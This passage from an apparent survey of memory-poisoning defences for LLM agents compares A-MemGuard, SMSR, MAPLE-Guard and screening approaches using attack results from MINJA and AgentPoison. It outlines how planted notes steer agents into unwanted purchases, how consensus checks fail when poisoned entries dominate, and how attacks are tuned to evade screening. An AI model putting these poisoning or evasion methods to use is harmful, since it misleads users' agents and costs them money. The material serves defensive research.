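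With GPT-4o mini as both agent and guard, the defence rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 the maximum score of 1.0.

Decay can't correct a mistake like this, and may favour the poisoned notes. If scores halve every 90 days and the agent ignores any note below 0.5, a poisoned note that starts at 1.0 stays in use for 90 days, while a genuine note that starts at 0.8 drops out after 61. Decay limits how long one planted note can do harm, but Dong and colleagues observe that an attacker can plant it shortly before the victim's request.

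### Comparing what several memories imply

A note that looks harmless alone may stand out when the agent compares what it implies with what other notes imply. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, built a defence on this idea. It works in five steps:

1. For a new request, the agent retrieves several related notes, four by default.
2. The model takes each note separately and explains what it implies for the request. The program reduces each explanation to a *reasoning path*, a chain of things and the relations between them.
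3. The program scores how far each path departs from the others, and drops any note whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected path in a separate store of lessons.
5. The agent makes a plan from the remaining notes. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it.

In the rebooking task, three notes might record earlier changes with this airline that went through without a lounge pass. The paths based on them go straight from the cancelled flight to a new booking. The path based on the false note includes a purchase before the booking, so the program drops it.

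Wei and colleagues tested this against *AgentPoison* and attacks like MINJA. The table's ranges cover four combinations of model and retrieval method for *AgentPoison*, and two models for the MINJA-type attack.

| Measure | No defence | A-MemGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health agent: attack success at retrieval | 100% | 0–2% |
| Health agent: attack success on the whole task | 100% | 6–36% |
| Question-answering agent: attack success on the whole task | 28–54% | 18–43% |
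| MINJA-type attack on exam questions | 66–67% | 23–26% |
| Health agent: accuracy on harmless tasks | 49–83% | 39–75% |

The paper's main claim, that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%, fits only the first row. The first two rows are also hard to reconcile, because poisoned records that reached the agent in at most 2% of tasks can't have caused 36% of tasks to fail. The whole-task figure probably includes some ordinary mistakes. The health results seem to come from 47 tasks, so 6% would be three tasks and 36% would be seventeen.

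With the defence in place, retrieving eight notes instead of two cut whole-task attack success from 42% to 4%. The extra notes were mostly clean, so they helped outvote the poisoned ones in the consensus check. In the test by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, which had no such check, retrieving more notes gave poisoned ones more chances to appear.

The check fails when most of the retrieved entries are false. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that fills the memory with consistent false entries until they become the consensus. For one target, Chen, Gao and colleagues found that an average of 2.6 of the four retrieved entries were poisoned. When they tested A-MemGuard against their attack on patient records, it flagged 75.6% of the retrieved poisoned entries, but also 44.9% of the genuine ones.

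Comparing notes can also reject useful updates. If three old notes place the fee waiver on the disruption page and one new note places it in the app, the new note is the outlier. Relying on consensus therefore conflicts with the main purpose of an adaptive memory, which is to keep up with change. Early on, the memory may also hold too few notes to compare. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard to its own benchmark, skipped the check when only one record was available.

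*SMSR* (2026) also tested a simpler check, which compares the model's answers with and without its memory and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. This check let through 3.8% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for *SMSR*'s own method. But the questions were about the policies of an invented company, which the model couldn't know without its memory, so the check flagged the false answers. It would presumably flag true ones as well.

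*SMSR* has the advantage of mathematically limiting attack success, which it does by using random subsets of the memory. In a simplified version, the agent answers many times, each time reading a random 3 of 20 entries, and takes a majority vote. One poisoned entry appears in only 15% of the subsets, so it can't change the majority. With four poisoned entries, 51% of the subsets would contain at least one, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

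### Guards that learn from attacks

A-MemGuard should improve with experience, because it stores lessons, and a plan that resembles an earlier rejected path triggers a second look. In a test on the health agent, removing the lessons raised whole-task attack success only from 36% to 41%, a difference of perhaps two tasks. Removing the consensus check as well raised it to 71%. The lessons had more effect on accuracy, which fell from 64% to 38% without them. Accuracy also fell, from 64% to 47%, when the agent retrieved eight lessons at a time instead of four.

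A defence that learns from its own judgements can reinforce its mistakes. If poisoned notes are in the majority, A-MemGuard treats the reasoning path based on clean notes as the anomaly and saves it as a lesson. When the agent later makes a correct plan, that lesson leads it to reconsider. An attacker who wins one vote this way gains an advantage in later ones.

*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) learns from outcomes instead of agreement. In one of its test settings, an entry from a successful task starts with a trust score of 0.78 and an entry from a failed task starts with 0.42. The agent that wrote the entry also gains or loses reputation. Adding this system to PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, raised PIGuard's score for correct results under attack by 4.8 points on commonsense questions and 14.2 points on questions about long conversations. But the guard learned from the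 benchmark's judgement of whether each answer was correct, and an agent that buys an unnecessary lounge pass and then books the flight would still record a success.

### Restoring an earlier memory

If a defence detects poison after the agent has stored it, the simplest repair is to restore a copy of the memory saved before the attack. Suppose the false note entered the memory on 1 March and the traveller notices an odd purchase on 1 April. Restoring the copy from 28 February removes the note and everything the agent derived from it, but it also removes every legitimate note from March, including the one about the waiver's move to the app.

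With recorded sources, the program can repair its memory more selectively by deleting the false note and following the links to whatever depends on it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a product, Zep Agent Skills, that links each stored skill to the records of the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those records, the product withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired. Both kinds of repair require knowing which note was false, and neither recovers money the agent has already spent.

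*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes another mechanism for repairing a poisoned memory. It compares the mechanism with A-MemGuard and with models that clean retrieved notes before the agent reads them.

### Screening and false alarms

Most memory defences rely at some point on a model to judge whether text is suspicious. *HEAMS* (2026) used MPBench's attacks to test such screening on the memory system MilaMem. Without screening, 60% of 360 attacks influenced the agent's answer. The share fell to 11.4% when a model screened notes both before storage and after retrieval.

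A screening model that catches more attacks often blocks more harmless requests too. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's attack requests. An instruction written for the attacks on patient records caught 131 of those 135 attacks but none of the 135 shopping attacks. A general instruction to flag any potential risk caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on patient records.

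Chen, Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off with an attack they designed to pass such screening. Screening cut MINJA's success rate to 0–15%, but their own attack still succeeded in 57–91% of cases. In a comparison of nine screening methods, the three with no false alarms caught at most 3.3% of the attack's records. The other six caught at least 40%, but also flagged 20–100% of harmless records.

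Most agents are rarely under attack, so it also matters how a defence affects normal use. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. One searched for suspicious phrases, and another checked sources, though the conversations contained no source information for it to check. A third used a model to screen each message before storage and blocked 9 of 2,250. None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Running all four together increased token use by 4.5%.

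The fourth defence, which used a model to judge notes after retrieval, made more mistakes. It dropped only 2.2% of the notes it judged, but each question drew on ten notes, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 dropped notes, only two should have been dropped. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the loss turned a right answer into a wrong one. Bhowmik suggests that the filter made these mistakes because it saw a short note without the question or the original message. Giving it both might help but would use more tokens.

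A false alarm matters more when the missing note is the only record of a fact. An agent can often answer a question about an old conversation from the remaining nine notes, but it may have only one note saying that the traveller's passport expires in June.

### Planners that share a memory

Redundant planners that read the same memory share its errors, and the effect could be large. In Tian and colleagues' measurements, a planted record reached the agent in 46.5% of cases, and the agent then followed it 76.6% of the time.

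Suppose three planners use that memory and vote on each decision. They send the same request to the same store, so either all of them receive the record or none does. If they receive it and decide independently whether to follow it, a majority follows it 86.1% of the time, so the attack succeeds in 0.465 × 0.861 = 40% of all cases. It would succeed against a single planner in 35.6% of cases, so voting makes the attack slightly more effective.

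If each planner has its own memory and the attacker poisons only one, the other two can outvote the affected planner as long as neither makes the same mistake for another reason. If the attacker poisons all three, and each planner independently retrieves and follows the poisoned record 35.6% of the time, the majority follows it in 29% of cases, which is only slightly better than with a shared memory.

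| Arrangement | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| One planner | 35.6% |
| Three planners, one shared memory | 40% |
| Three planners, separate memories, all poisoned | 29% |
| Three planners, separate memories, one poisoned | 0% from the poison alone |

These figures are calculated from one attack on one memory system, and they assume the stores are independent, which favours the defence. Three copies of one model that read the same forum will tend to save the same false note, so separate stores also need separate sources. Against an attack like MINJA, it is more useful to separate users' memories, because this keeps the attacker's records out of the victim's memory. Dong and colleagues warn that an attacker who hijacks the victim's account could still reach that memory.

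Separate memories take more work, because each planner has to write, search and maintain its own. New information also spreads more slowly if the planners divide the routine tasks. Suppose each cancellation goes to one of three planners at random, and all three vote only on expensive bookings. With a shared memory, all three can use the fact that the fee waiver has moved to the app after one cancellation. With separate memories, it takes an average of 2.5 cancellations before two planners, a majority, have recorded the change, and 5.5 before all three have. Having every planner handle every task avoids the delay but roughly triples the work.

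A compromise is to give each planner a private memory and share only the notes that pass a check. *MAPLE-Guard* does this, and checks a note when an agent writes it, when it moves to shared memory and when another agent retrieves it. For the waiver, the check could be to look in the airline's app, so that the planners share a confirmed fact instead of an unverified claim. A note that passes the check by mistake still reaches every planner.

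Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard in a group of cooperating agents while an attacker fed them misinformation. The group completed 95% of its tasks with A-MemGuard, 87% with a model that screened the notes, and 80% without a defence. The experiment did not compare shared with separate memories, so the size of the difference between them is known only from calculations like the one above.
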